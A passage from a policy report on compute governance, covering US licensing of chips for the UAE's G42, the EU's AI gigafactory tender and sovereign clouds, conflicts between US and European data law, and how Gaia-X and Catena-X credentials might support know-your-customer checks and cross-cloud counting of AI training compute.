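A refusal would also hurt American companies. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in Stargate UAE, Microsoft has invested in G42, and Nvidia wants to sell the remaining chips. The UAE has promised $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States. An official who found a serious violation would have to weigh it against these interests, whereas waiting before the first delivery would have done much less harm.

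The United States' decision in July to ease its controls, about two months after the first chips arrived, supports this concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's defence partnership, its support for Operation Epic Fury, an American military operation against Iran, its commitment to preventing diversion, and its promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in the United States. The bureau did not publish audit results. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that help against Iran did not prove that the UAE could keep a data centre secure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

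Critics also see a conflict of interest. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee reported that people and companies connected to the UAE invested half a billion dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the president's inauguration. The July rule promised favourable treatment of licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency issued by the Trump family's company to make a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House denies any conflict of interest. The timing makes it harder to trust a system whose terms and audit results are secret, though it does not prove that the investments influenced chip policy.

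The approval expires in April 2027, so G42 will soon have to satisfy Washington again, which limits the loss of American leverage. Short approvals are probably the most useful feature of the Emirati arrangement, and other regulators could copy them. But they work only if the threat to refuse renewal is credible, and in July the United States relaxed the terms without waiting for a published record of compliance.

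If G42 became American, Washington could give orders to its head office and would depend less on future chip shipments for leverage. Abu Dhabi would still control the land and electricity, but it would have given up part of the ownership that made G42's cloud sovereign.

### Security and AI safety

The published controls are designed to keep American chips and computing power away from China and other adversaries. They would do little about an approved customer who trained a dangerous model. The public terms include no compute threshold, test for dangerous capabilities or duty to report AI accidents. OpenAI could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP in Abu Dhabi without breaking these terms, although California's law would still apply to it as a developer. An Emirati ministry training a model for its own use might have no comparable duties.

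A 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 may go further. According to the UAE Embassy, it sets binding standards for "responsible AI" as well as cybersecurity and export controls. The embassy does not describe the standards, so it is unclear whether they go beyond general principles.

Security controls can still help a safety regulator by protecting models from theft and keeping customer records. In the next set of licence terms, the United States could also require large training runs to be reported, using the same inspectors and records. The UAE might accept this requirement more readily than a new international treaty, but other countries would have to rely on Washington to share what it learned.

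### States that refuse audits or have other suppliers

G42 hopes other members of Pax Silica will copy its system. Pax Silica is an American-led group for securing the AI supply chain, whose members include Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. But the UAE was unusually willing to accept foreign oversight. It has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, and American customs officers already inspect travellers at Abu Dhabi's airport.

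European governments would have less reason to agree. As of July 2026, the bureau enforced its worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips only for certain groups of countries and for companies from Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. A French cloud serving French customers could generally buy Nvidia chips without a licence, so Washington could not make an audit a licence condition. To use the Gulf model there, the United States would first have to threaten an ally's chip supply. Malaysia and the other four countries that the November rule added to the licence requirement are more likely candidates.

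A government that objects to American inspectors might accept auditors it helped to choose. The Emirati arrangement already includes outside validation and oversight by both governments. A similar agreement could have auditors check customer files inside the country and send Washington only confirmation that they found no barred customers. That would better protect customers' privacy, but Washington would have to trust the auditors.

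A second chip supplier would weaken the arrangement even if the government let American inspectors in. A state could put Nvidia chips in one data centre and Huawei chips in another, and allow American audits only in the first. Inspectors would then see part of a customer's compute and could mistake it for the whole. G42 removed its Huawei equipment, but a country with a good supply of Chinese chips could refuse to do the same. Huawei's low output makes it difficult to build a frontier-scale data centre with its chips for now, though a smaller one could already serve many users.

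## Europe's sovereign clouds and AI gigafactories

The United States could ask for customer checks in the Gulf because it controlled the supply of chips. European governments have leverage because they are paying for some of the data centres themselves. The EU plans to buy computing time at up to seven very large sites, called AI gigafactories, and a buyer of that size can put conditions in the contract. Most of the EU's conditions concern foreign control. Operators will have to screen their users, but neither the law behind the programme nor the tender's minimum requirements make them add up a developer's compute or check whether its model is dangerous.

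### The AI factories

EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking that owns LUMI, buys supercomputers for the EU and 35 participating countries. It is now building "AI factories" around them to give companies and researchers computing time, training and technical help. EuroHPC JU (2026) counted 19 AI factories and 13 affiliated "antennas" in April 2026. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) lists the machines behind the first 13 factories: three supercomputers already suited to AI, one upgrade and nine new systems. Not all of these machines exist yet, and EuroHPC JU published its decision to open the tender for Poland's only in November 2026.

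JUPITER, in Germany, is the most powerful, with the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. At 40 percent of its rated speed, it could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in 12 days. A European public computer could therefore already train a model above the threshold if one project had the whole machine, but many projects share it. According to the preamble of *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the AI factories can mainly develop "middle-range" models, and the next frontier models will need sites with at least three to four times as many of the best chips. The regulation gave EuroHPC JU the power to support such sites.

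### The gigafactory tender

EuroHPC JU invited bids on 30 July 2026. The table shows the main terms in its *Tender Specifications* (2026), with training times calculated at 40 percent of rated speed.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million each | €200 million each |
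| Possible EU money for the expansion | Up to €400 million each | Up to €800 million each |
| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP after expansion | 3.9 days | 2.9 days |
| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP after expansion | 39 days | 29 days |

Together, the seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But any one site could train a model above the California and New York thresholds in less than six weeks.

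The announced investment is €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that only about €1 billion of the EU money is firm and that member states are expected to match it. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034.

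Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December 2026. Some governments needed more time to approve their share, so EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027. Winners will have up to 18 months after signing to open, so some sites may not operate until the second half of 2028 or later.

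The regulation allowed the EU either to own part of the hardware or to buy computing time in advance. The tender uses advance purchase, so the consortia will own the machines. The EU can contribute up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. Matching money from governments can bring the public share to about a third, and the consortia sell the remaining capacity.

Companies from OECD countries and certain other partners can join a consortium, so American companies are eligible. But the company that leads it, the coordinator, must be under EU control, and the staff of the coordinator or the host must run the core systems from inside the EU. The regulation tests control with the ownership rules from the EU's anti-money-laundering law. Egan and Heim wanted this kind of beneficial-owner check for large AI customers, but the EU applies it to the company in charge of the data centre.

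The chips will mostly come from the United States, at least at first. CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. Bidders may propose European chips for the expansion. EuroHPC JU expects bidders to be running European-controlled cloud and AI software by the fourth year of operation.

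### Sovereign clouds on the market

Some European clouds are growing without this programme. One is STACKIT, which belongs to the Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl. Schwarz has announced an €11 billion data centre at Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, with room for up to 100,000 AI chips. It would be about as large as the biggest planned gigafactories, but the gigafactory rules would apply only if it became part of a winning bid.

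American companies offer sovereign clouds in Europe either by owning them through local companies or by licensing their technology to local operators. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. Amazon owns it through German companies, and it has its own billing and metering systems. In France, Google licenses its technology to S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, and Microsoft licenses its technology to Bleu, a venture of Orange and Capgemini.

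Whether these clouds count as sovereign depends on which criteria are used. France's SecNumCloud certificate limits each non-European shareholder to 24 percent of a provider's capital or votes, and all such shareholders together to 39 percent. These limits exclude AWS's subsidiary but not S3NS. In October 2025, the European Commission published a scale for its own cloud purchases that rates suppliers from 0 to 4 against eight objectives, including jurisdiction, operations and the supply chain.

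The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, would create an EU-wide legal framework for strengthening the cloud and AI industry. The European Parliament and the Council must both approve it, so its sovereignty criteria could change and do not yet bind any provider. The negotiations matter for compute governance because legislators could decide which customer records a sovereign cloud must keep and which authorities may see them. If they define sovereignty only as protection from foreign access, the law could make those records harder to use without giving a European regulator any new right to them.

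### Who gets time on the AI factories

Applicants for computing time at an AI factory must be established in an EU country or in one associated with certain EU programmes. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allocates up to 30 percent of EuroHPC JU's share of computing time to industrial projects and up to 25 percent to scientific AI projects. Small companies pay nothing for innovation projects. Because eligibility depends on where an applicant is established, a start-up in Sofia with a parent company in Shanghai might qualify, although individual calls set further conditions.

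Vetting depends on the size of the request. A panel of experts selects the large industrial projects, while EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) offers newcomers a small allocation within two working days, after a check of eligibility and technical needs. Winners of certain EU grants skip the evaluation. For AI and data-intensive projects, EuroHPC JU judges excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan. These criteria are sensible for allocating scarce research time, but a project could score highly on all of them and still produce a model that helps people make weapons. Afterwards, users generally have to acknowledge the support in publications, contribute to events and submit a report, according to EuroHPC JU.

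The institutions that run the machines have their own rules, some stricter than a commercial cloud's. *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) sets out the rules for a EuroHPC supercomputer in Sofia. Every user needs a personal account, with a name and email address on file. Users' jobs and data must match the approved proposal, and the operator must agree in writing to any important change. Users may not resell their access or do military work. The operator monitors network traffic and machine use, and can cancel jobs or ban users.

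Kolev's rules also let every user of the machine look up how much compute each project has used, which a commercial cloud would not publish. But the operator may delete the records of individual jobs six months after a project ends, possibly before an investigator asks for them. The operator also does not routinely inspect users' data. Where the AI Act applies to a project, its users must manage the risks and keep the documentation.

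Other hosts have similar powers. CINECA (2024), which runs the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy, forbids users to share their login details without permission. CEA's *TGCC User Policy* (2025) allows a French public computing centre to ban anyone who breaks its rules.

EuroHPC JU should be able to work out a developer's total computing use more easily than a federation of private clouds could. It awards the EU's share of time on all its machines, so it could use its own records to compare a company's projects in several countries. But national authorities award other shares, and Regulation 2026/150 adds no duty for them to report each developer's use. The regulation also provides for EuroHPC JU to connect qualifying national supercomputers to its network, which could give developers more places to apply for computing time.

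### Screening at the gigafactories

The gigafactory tender is stricter about checking users' identities. It requires each site to have "a robust screening mechanism" for everyone who wants access. This applies to the whole facility, including any chips that a hyperscaler rents and resells, which closes the gap that resellers leave in other identity checks.

Each site will also have a public governance body made up of representatives of the Commission and the governments that fund the site. Non-EU organisations that could raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security must get this body's approval for access. The body will also monitor what types of users the site has and how the site screens them.

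The consortia will design the screening themselves. EuroHPC JU scores it as part of service quality, which is worth 15 of the 100 points for technical quality, so a bidder with a weak plan might lose only a few points. The screening also concentrates on risks from outside the EU. A French company training a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not need the public body's approval.

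The screening also does not produce a compute total, and a gigafactory has several sellers. EuroHPC JU says it allocates the EU's computing time and each government manages its own. The consortium sells capacity commercially, and a hyperscaler may resell some of it. A developer that got 5,000 H100-equivalents from each of these four would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks, compared with eight weeks using one seller's share alone. The problem of the four-company federation can therefore arise inside a single building. The consortium could solve it by combining the four accounts, but the tender's minimum requirements do not include this.

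Under the regulation, the host must send EuroHPC JU an audit report and usage data by 31 January each year. These cover only the EU's share of computing time in the previous year. Data on a training run that finished in March might not reach EuroHPC JU until ten months later.

The site's operators must also comply with the AI Act, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on developers. Gigafactories must offer some services that include safety guardrails and tools for auditing compliance. These come with ready-made models at the top of the service range. A developer that wants to train its own model can rent the hardware and install its own software.

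The regulation also allows the EU to give free computing time to developers of "open-frontier" models, chosen through a competition. The developers would have to make these models widely available. If they publish the weights, no cloud provider can withdraw the model, so any conditions on access to compute have to be applied before release. The EU could, for example, withhold part of the computing time until it had seen the results of the developer's risk assessment under the AI Act.

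Such conditions have a legal basis. EuroHPC JU's governing board can write special access rules for security-related projects that use the EU's computing time, and the agreements with the consortia must allow the EU to scrutinize each site effectively. A developer asking for a large allocation could have to state its planned compute, name its beneficial owners and let the site share usage data with the Commission's AI Office. To cover commercial customers too, EuroHPC JU would have to put these terms in its contract with the consortium, as it has with screening. The terms could also be added in the expansion phase, when the EU has to sign new contracts before it pays for more capacity.

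The Commission would not be a fully independent supervisor, because it enforces the AI Act and also represents the EU on EuroHPC JU's governing board, where the EU holds half the votes on most gigafactory decisions. If a publicly funded European model did badly on a safety test, the Commission would have to choose between delaying its own project and accepting the risk.

### American warrants and European secrecy

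In 2013 Microsoft refused to give American investigators emails stored in Dublin. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while the dispute was before the Supreme Court. The law covers any data in the "possession, custody, or control" of a provider under American jurisdiction, including customer records, so an investigator could obtain names, payments and usage logs. But the investigator needs a warrant or another legal order in each case, and the law does not require providers to report regularly on their AI customers.

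European law restricts the same transfers. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can send personal data abroad in response to a foreign court order only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, or the GDPR provides another ground for the transfer. The EU's Data Act gives similar protection to non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU, which would include many machine logs. A large order for chips may also be a trade secret, because competitors can infer a developer's plans from its size and dates.

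An American provider could therefore receive an order that it can obey only by breaking European law. It can ask an American court to consider the conflict, but the CLOUD Act's own procedure for this is available only when the foreign country has an agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom does. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

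The gigafactory tender is meant to avoid this conflict by keeping the data away from foreign authorities. The site must store and process its operational data, including logs and telemetry, only in the EU and under a member state's jurisdiction. One clause forbids access by "ineligible" foreign countries, which might not include the United States, since American companies can join a consortium. But other clauses require protection from unauthorised access under any non-EU law, which would presumably cover an American warrant for a gigafactory's logs.

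### Customer records out of the parent's reach

The data that a sovereign cloud keeps from an American parent can include the customer and usage records that an American know-your-customer rule needs. How much this weakens the rule depends on who holds the records:

| Cloud | Holder of customer and usage records | Reach of an American order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AWS region in Germany | AWS | Strong |
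| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS's German subsidiary | Probably strong in law, weaker in practice if only European staff can retrieve the records |
| S3NS or Bleu | The French operator | Weak, because the American company supplies technology but does not sign up the customers |
| STACKIT | Schwarz Group | Weak, although the group also has Lidl shops in the United States |
| A gigafactory's own service | The consortium | Weak by design |
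| A hyperscaler's block in a gigafactory | The hyperscaler, which has to support the site's screening | Strong for the hyperscaler's records |

The two AWS rows show how separation can split a total that AWS could previously calculate. If a developer rents chips in Virginia and in an ordinary German region, AWS can add up the two bills. If the developer moves the German half to the European Sovereign Cloud, the second bill is in a separate system. Amazon may still have a legal right to the figure, but it has told its European customers that the two systems are separate, and it would have to explain why it was combining the bills.

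Hyperscalers that rent part of a gigafactory (the last row) do not have to meet its general sovereignty conditions, but the site's duty to screen users still applies to their customers. The rented part could have better oversight than the rest, because European officials could examine the screening and American investigators could ask the hyperscaler for its files.

The same barrier affects the American rule on remote access to chips. A gigafactory with Nvidia chips would need an American licence to give a Chinese company remote access to more than 757 H100s. EuroHPC JU expects bidders to plan for export control compliance. A site's own screening might stop the sale, but an American official who wanted proof of compliance could not simply demand the site's logs.

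A European authority could check them and send Washington only a yes or no, much as local auditors could under the Gulf model. But it would need a legal basis for answering. Without one, even an operator with nothing to hide may stay silent, since an unlawful disclosure could bring a fine in Europe.

### National control and the wider view

There is a good argument that sovereign clouds strengthen oversight. Lehdonvirta and colleagues considered control over territory the most enforceable kind, and a German regulator can question STACKIT's managers without waiting for a head office in Seattle. A gigafactory should be even easier to oversee, because one coordinator must be able to act for the whole consortium, and the host government knows the building and helps pay for it. Even a gigafactory with sites in several countries must have one management and operate as one technical system, so its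 coordinator should be able to count the compute at every site.

The opposing argument is that when a developer splits a run across several clouds, no single provider has records of the whole run. Suppose the run is split between a gigafactory, STACKIT and an American region of AWS. European regulators can get records from the gigafactory and STACKIT far more easily than from AWS, and American officials have the reverse problem. AWS alone might once have held a record of the run's total compute. If governments care most about very large runs, losing that record could matter more than gaining better access to each site.

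Both arguments have force, but the second is weaker inside the EU. The GDPR does not stop companies from sending personal data to another member state merely because it crosses a border. A common EU law could therefore require gigafactories, AI factories and commercial clouds to report large customers to the same office. The EU lacks such a reporting duty but can create one without a treaty. A reporting system between the EU and the United States would need an agreement that protected Europeans' data and gave both sides something in return.

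National control also helps a regulator only if the responsible body has the power to act. The governance body at a gigafactory can refuse a foreign customer, a change of ownership or a new strategic purpose for the site. The regulation gives it no express power to stop a training run, so a government that wanted to stop one would have to rely on the contract, the Commission's powers over the developer or its own national law.

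## Shared trust rules in Europe's Gaia-X and Catena-X

A reporting system that covers many clouds needs independent companies to accept one another's identity checks and follow the same rules. Two European projects have worked on that problem for years, but for sharing business data. Gaia-X began in 2019 as a plan to link Europe's clouds, and now mainly writes rules and checks whether companies follow them. Catena-X, which more than 1,000 companies have joined, uses related rules in the car industry. Both support dataspaces, in which organisations exchange data on agreed terms without putting it all in one place.

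### From a European cloud to a set of rules

Gaia-X's organisers presented a concept paper at Germany's Digital Summit on 29 October 2019, according to a later GAIA-X brochure. The German economy ministry, BMWK, had developed the proposal with French partners to create a new generation of data infrastructure for Europe. The German Federal Government's *Common digital infrastructure for Europe* described Gaia-X as "a platform for storing data in external data centres", which sounds much like a cloud. Data Center Post (2020) reported that when ministers launched the project in June 2020, its backers intended to bundle existing European cloud services.

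Gaia-X's members disagreed about what they were building. Francesco Bonfiglio, its first chief executive, recalls in the AI Now Institute's *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed* that some wanted a European hyperscaler, some wanted a lobby against American companies, and others wanted a standards body that could write compulsory rules. Bonfiglio himself wanted a federation of European providers. He thought that together they could match a hyperscaler's services, capacity and geographical reach, which none of them could do alone.

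Nobody built that federation. Bonfiglio blames lobbies inside and outside the association for removing or weakening its requirements. He still defends admitting Microsoft and Amazon, because competition rules required the association to be open to all. He says the European Commission supported Gaia-X but could not make it a mandatory standard, because Gaia-X was only an association. If he started again, he would create a think tank to define the standard and a separate company to build and sell services.

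ITPro's *Gaia-X* described slow decisions and infighting in the project's early years. The French cloud company Scaleway, a founding member, left in 2021. Baur's *European ambitions captured by American clouds* (2026) finds it paradoxical that a project meant to challenge the dominant foreign providers admitted them as members. Baur argues that Gaia-X still pursues digital sovereignty, but in a broad sense and through "compliance by design", which means building the rules into services from the start.

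The German government also stopped seeing Gaia-X as a direct rival to the American clouds. Ernst Stöckl-Pukall, head of digital policy at the economy ministry, said it would be "impossible to copy the hyperscalers" because they were much too strong, according to Computer Weekly. Gaia-X's published mission is now to create a de facto standard through specifications, rules, policies and a verification framework, and it does not include running servers.

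### What Gaia-X has delivered

Gaia-X (2026) reported in April that a catalogue run by CISPE, a European cloud trade association, listed more than 600 services. Of these, 14, or about 2 percent, met the requirements for Label Level 3, Gaia-X's strictest label. Gaia-X also counted more than 200 use cases, but these ranged from experiments to "first real-world implementations", so the total is weak evidence of how many companies rely on them.

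The number of working dataspaces is a better measure. Speakers at Gaia-X's summit in November 2025 said Europe had more than 15, and two projects, Data4NuclearX in the nuclear industry and Decade-X in aerospace, presented their use of the trust rules. A European Commission newsletter on the summit still listed moving from pilots to operational scale as future work.

Forrester's *Gaia-X And The Sovereign Cloud* found that Gaia-X had not brought production-ready services to market but had pushed the hyperscalers to speed up their own sovereignty offers. Forrester's *Gaia-X Is Back, But Only Adoption Will Signal Success* was more hopeful once companies could use Gaia-X's clearing houses to demonstrate compliance. It warned that Gaia-X would have no future if companies found cheaper or easier ways to move their data.

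In *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned*, published on berthub.eu, the Dutch technologist Bert Hubert complains that people present Gaia-X as Europe's answer to Amazon's cloud, although he concedes that neither the EU nor Gaia-X claims this. Ahle, Gaia-X's current chief executive, replies in *Gaia-X Lives* that a federation is bound to be more complex than a single proprietary platform, and that Europe has to accept that complexity if it wants to be independent.

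Bonfiglio says that European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 26 to 10 percent between 2017 and 2020. Gaia-X has not reversed the decline, but it is very unlikely to have caused it, since the decline was nearly over when the association began.

The association has since concentrated on getting companies to use what it has written. In June 2026, Gaia-X told its members that dataspaces "fail when governance and trust are not operationalised and automated". It has also become an official liaison to European and international standards bodies. That role could eventually make up for the lack of authority that Bonfiglio described, because a law can refer to a formal standard much more easily than to an association's rulebook. In October it announced a change of leadership, and in November it presented its plans for 2027 to 400 people in Vienna, according to Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel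 lockte 400 Teilnehmer aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026).

### Credentials, clearing houses and labels

A company that joins a Gaia-X dataspace first describes itself in a digital file, with details such as its legal name, registration number and address, and signs the file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the company signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. *XFSC* (2025) explains that these files are verifiable credentials, a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), and that participants issue them without going through a central office.

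A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement may still be false. Gaia-X therefore relies on outside bodies to confirm some facts. A notary service can look up a registration number in an official register and sign the result, and an auditor can sign a security certificate. In its architecture document, Gaia-X calls such bodies trust service providers, and each dataspace designates the ones it accepts.

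The company sends its credentials to a Gaia-X Digital Clearing House. Several independent firms run these clearing houses, all using the same rules. The clearing house's software checks that every required statement is present and correctly formatted, and that the signatures come from accepted bodies. *XFSC* calls this approach "compliance as code". If the credentials pass, the clearing house signs a new credential confirming this, which the company can show to new partners.

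Labels work in the same way but set higher requirements for cloud services. At the lower levels, a provider can meet many criteria with its own signed declaration, while the higher levels depend more on outside certificates. Customers can use the labels to decide whether to trust a cloud provider, but to comply with a KYC rule, the provider would need evidence about whether to trust its customers. The same file format can carry both kinds of evidence, but Gaia-X has put much more work into describing providers and their services than into investigating who buys them.

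### One exchange from request to transfer

Catena-X shows how companies use such credentials. For example, a carmaker may need the carbon footprint of a seat frame from a supplier.

Both companies must first register. Under Catena-X's *CX-0013 Identity of Member Companies*, an onboarding service provider validates each company's details. The company then receives two credentials, one containing the business partner number that identifies it throughout the network and one proving its membership. A digital wallet stores both credentials online and can present them to others on request.

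Each company also runs a connector, the software that handles its exchanges. The supplier uses its connector to list the carbon data in a catalogue with a machine-readable usage policy. The policy might allow access only to Catena-X members, permit use only for carbon reporting and require deletion after a year.

The carmaker's connector sends a short-lived token with its request for the catalogue. The supplier's connector uses the token to fetch the membership credential from the carmaker's wallet, then checks the credential's signature, issuer and revocation status. Catena-X's *Data Exchange with Self-Sovereign-Identity* (2024) names separate protocols for the exchange and for the proof of identity, so that software from different companies can work together.

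If the carmaker wants the data, its connector requests a contract on the terms in the policy. People call this step negotiation, although the software usually just accepts or rejects preset terms. Both connectors store the agreement. The supplier's connector then gives the carmaker temporary access, and the data goes directly to the carmaker. Neither the association nor the network's operator receives a copy.

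The supplier's software can enforce the policy's members-only rule because it checks membership before sending anything. It cannot make the carmaker delete the data a year later, or stop an engineer from pasting the figures into a spreadsheet for the purchasing department. *Data Trading and Monetization* (2024) describes a stricter design, where the connector keeps data inside a virtual container that enforces the agreed terms. This works only while the recipient uses the data in unaltered software, but a carmaker usually wants the data in its own systems.

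After the transfer, the supplier relies mainly on the contract. If it discovers a breach, it can complain, stop sharing data or sue. Jürgen Sturm of the parts maker ZF, quoted in Porsche's *The Supply Chain — Reimagined*, said that the data "remain with the respective companies, without exception". This is true in that no intermediary collects everyone's data, but a company that receives data under a contract also holds it.

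A cloud provider has an advantage over the seat supplier because it keeps the chips and can cut off a customer halfway through a job. It loses this advantage when the developer downloads the finished model, which is as easy to copy as a carbon figure.

### Why Catena-X grew

Twenty-eight companies founded the Catena-X consortium in spring 2021, and the German economy ministry contributed about €110 million, according to Porsche. Catena-X's structure resembles the one Bonfiglio would now choose for Gaia-X. An association writes the standards and governs the network, and a separate company, Cofinity-X, runs the core services and issues the business partner numbers. Cofinity-X's founding shareholders were ten industrial companies, including BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen, SAP and Siemens, according to Deutsche Telekom. The association has extended Cofinity-X's mandate to 2028.

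Members can choose their suppliers of connectors and applications, because other companies can sell both if they meet the association's requirements. Under Catena-X's *CX-0149 Dataspace Identity and Identification*, however, all members use a single wallet service for their digital identity. Only future releases will let them run their own wallets or get them from another provider.

Catena-X says its network has grown more than fivefold, to over 1,000 companies. Deutsche Telekom's *Hannover Messe 2026* (2026) gave a lower figure in the spring, "hundreds of registered users", but also reported tens of thousands of transactions a day. The two counts may use different definitions. Deutsche Telekom also has an interest in presenting the network as a success, because its subsidiary T-Systems sells Catena-X services and helped found Cofinity-X. Even so, Catena-X is clearly in regular use, and IDSA's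 *Industrial Data Spaces in Action 2026* (2026) uses it as the example of a dataspace in commercial operation.

The car industry had a practical reason to cooperate. A carmaker may need to trace a faulty part or calculate a car's carbon footprint, but hundreds of suppliers hold the information, and most of them also sell to its competitors. Without a common system, each supplier would have to send the same data to every carmaker in a different form. From 18 February 2027, EU law will also require certain batteries to have digital "passports" containing data from across the supply chain. Catena-X's *Data Space Accelerator* (2026) claims that shared standards have cut small companies' work on due diligence reports by a factor of 100. It also quotes a supplier that saves more than €10,000 on each carbon calculation. The association chose these examples itself, and they are probably among its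 best.

Large buyers also drove much of the adoption of Catena-X, since a parts maker that depends on BMW for half its sales has a strong reason to join, whatever it thinks of decentralised identity. BMW and Ford require suppliers to connect, and eight of the ten largest suppliers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland have registered, according to Deutsche Telekom's *T-Systems fast-tracks Catena-X supplier onboarding*. Automotive World's *Catena-X* reported that carmakers ran a joint recruitment drive in 2025, aiming to add more than 1,000 suppliers that year.

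Small companies have needed more persuasion. In 2026 the German economy ministry began paying them €15,000 or €30,000 to join the network and prove that they had exchanged data, according to Cofinity-X's *Which app provider is the perfect fit for me?* (2026). The scheme costs €23 million, enough to pay about 770 companies at the higher rate. The network has little more than 1,000 members, so some of its recent growth may be due more to the subsidy than to the savings.

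Catena-X also has members from rival countries, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Huawei, and in July 2026 it opened a link between European and Chinese car companies. American and Chinese cloud companies can evidently accept the same technical rules when the subject is car parts, but they would have much more to lose from rules about who may rent AI chips.

### Carrying KYC results between clouds

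Neither project has used its credentials to oversee AI computing, so how they would apply to it is an inference from how they work. The identity check is the easiest part to transfer. In the federation of four cloud companies, the French member could examine a developer's documents and owners, then sign a credential recording the result. The German member could verify the signature in seconds instead of repeating the work.

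To be useful to a cloud provider, the credential would have to show who the beneficial owners are, which sanctions lists the issuer consulted and when, and who is liable if the check was careless. Membership of Catena-X proves much less. But work on the necessary vocabulary has begun. The EU is planning a European Business Wallet, a digital identity for companies, and a W3C group is defining terms for it with a focus on KYC and anti-money-laundering checks, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-05-12* (2026).

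Clouds would also have to agree on whose credentials to accept. *A trust implementation model for cross-domain decentralized identity ecosystems* (2025) finds that no standard framework yet exists for trusting credentials from another industry or country. Catena-X avoided the problem by having one issuer. In May 2025, Ruland (2025) of Cofinity-X described plans for outside issuers, several clearing houses and members' own wallets in *The Future of SSI in Catena-X*. In August 2026, Catena-X (2026) asked a new expert group to design the change from a "single trust anchor" to a federated model. Companies have also tested a link between Japan's official company identity system and European dataspace credentials.

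More issuers would make the network easier to join from abroad, but harder to use for adding up each developer's compute. As long as Cofinity-X issues every business partner number, it can try to ensure that each company has only one. With ten issuers, a developer could register a different subsidiary with each and appear as ten unrelated customers. An oversight system would need a shared register linking companies to their owners.

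### Adding up compute without the customer's help

Wallets are also designed to let holders choose what to disclose, so a company can prove its identity without revealing everything about itself. But a developer willing to show a credential for passing its checks would have no reason to show one recording that it had used seven million chip-hours. Clouds would therefore have to report usage directly to whoever was counting it.

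Catena-X has a related difficulty in its supply chains. Under its "one-up/one-down" principle, a company sees only its direct customers and suppliers. The association has set up a working group to find ways to give companies "legitimate visibility" beyond their direct partners without centralising data or exposing business secrets. A data centre owner who can see a reseller but not the reseller's customers has much the same problem. If the working group finds a good method, regulators could try it on chains of cloud resellers.

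Tracing a customer through a reseller would still not show the customer's total use across clouds. Each cloud could sign a monthly statement listing the customer's identifier, the type of chip and the hours used. In the four-company example, where the developer's run reaches the EU's threshold after 29 days, each company would report 1.74 million chip-hours. An office that received all four statements would add these up to 6.96 million and know that the developer had probably crossed the threshold. It would not need to see any code, data or prices.

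Gaia-X's clearing houses already check signed files automatically and could probably process these statements. But they have no right to demand the statements, and they do not normally combine records about one customer. A law would have to give somebody the power to do both and protect the results, because a complete record of every developer's computing would interest spies and competitors.

| Task | What the dataspaces have | What compute oversight would have to add |
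|---|---|---|
| Verify a company | Checked company details and a signed membership credential | Checks of owners and sanctions, with a date and a liable issuer |
| Recognise it on every cloud | Catena-X's business partner number | A register linking subsidiaries and shell companies |
| Count its compute | No equivalent | Signed usage statements and an office entitled to add them up |
| Make everyone take part | Contracts and pressure from buyers | A law, or purchasing terms with similar reach |
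| Stop a job | Partners can refuse a company whose credential someone has revoked | Repeated checks during the job and a duty to cut off access |

The last task requires more frequent credential checks as well as a new duty. A connector mostly checks credentials when two companies make a contract or start a transfer. That is enough for a carbon figure that takes a second to send, but a training run lasts for months. If a regulator had the developer's credential revoked on day 20 of a 90-day run, a cloud that had checked it only on day 1 would continue the run for another 70 days. A daily check would be simple to program, but members would have to agree in advance to end a paying customer's job if the credential failed the check.

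They may not want to. In the car industry, the companies that wanted the rules were also the large buyers, so they could impose them on their suppliers. In the cloud market, the largest buyers are the AI developers that a regulator would want to watch. A small national cloud that has just won a contract for 2,500 chips is unlikely to report its customer to a counting office if a competing cloud does not.

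Public buyers could do part of what BMW and Ford did. The EU could require usage statements from any gigafactory that sells it computing time, and governments could do the same when they buy cloud services. That would cover clouds that depend on public money, and their commercial customers too if the contracts required it. A cloud with enough private customers could do without the public contracts and ignore the terms.

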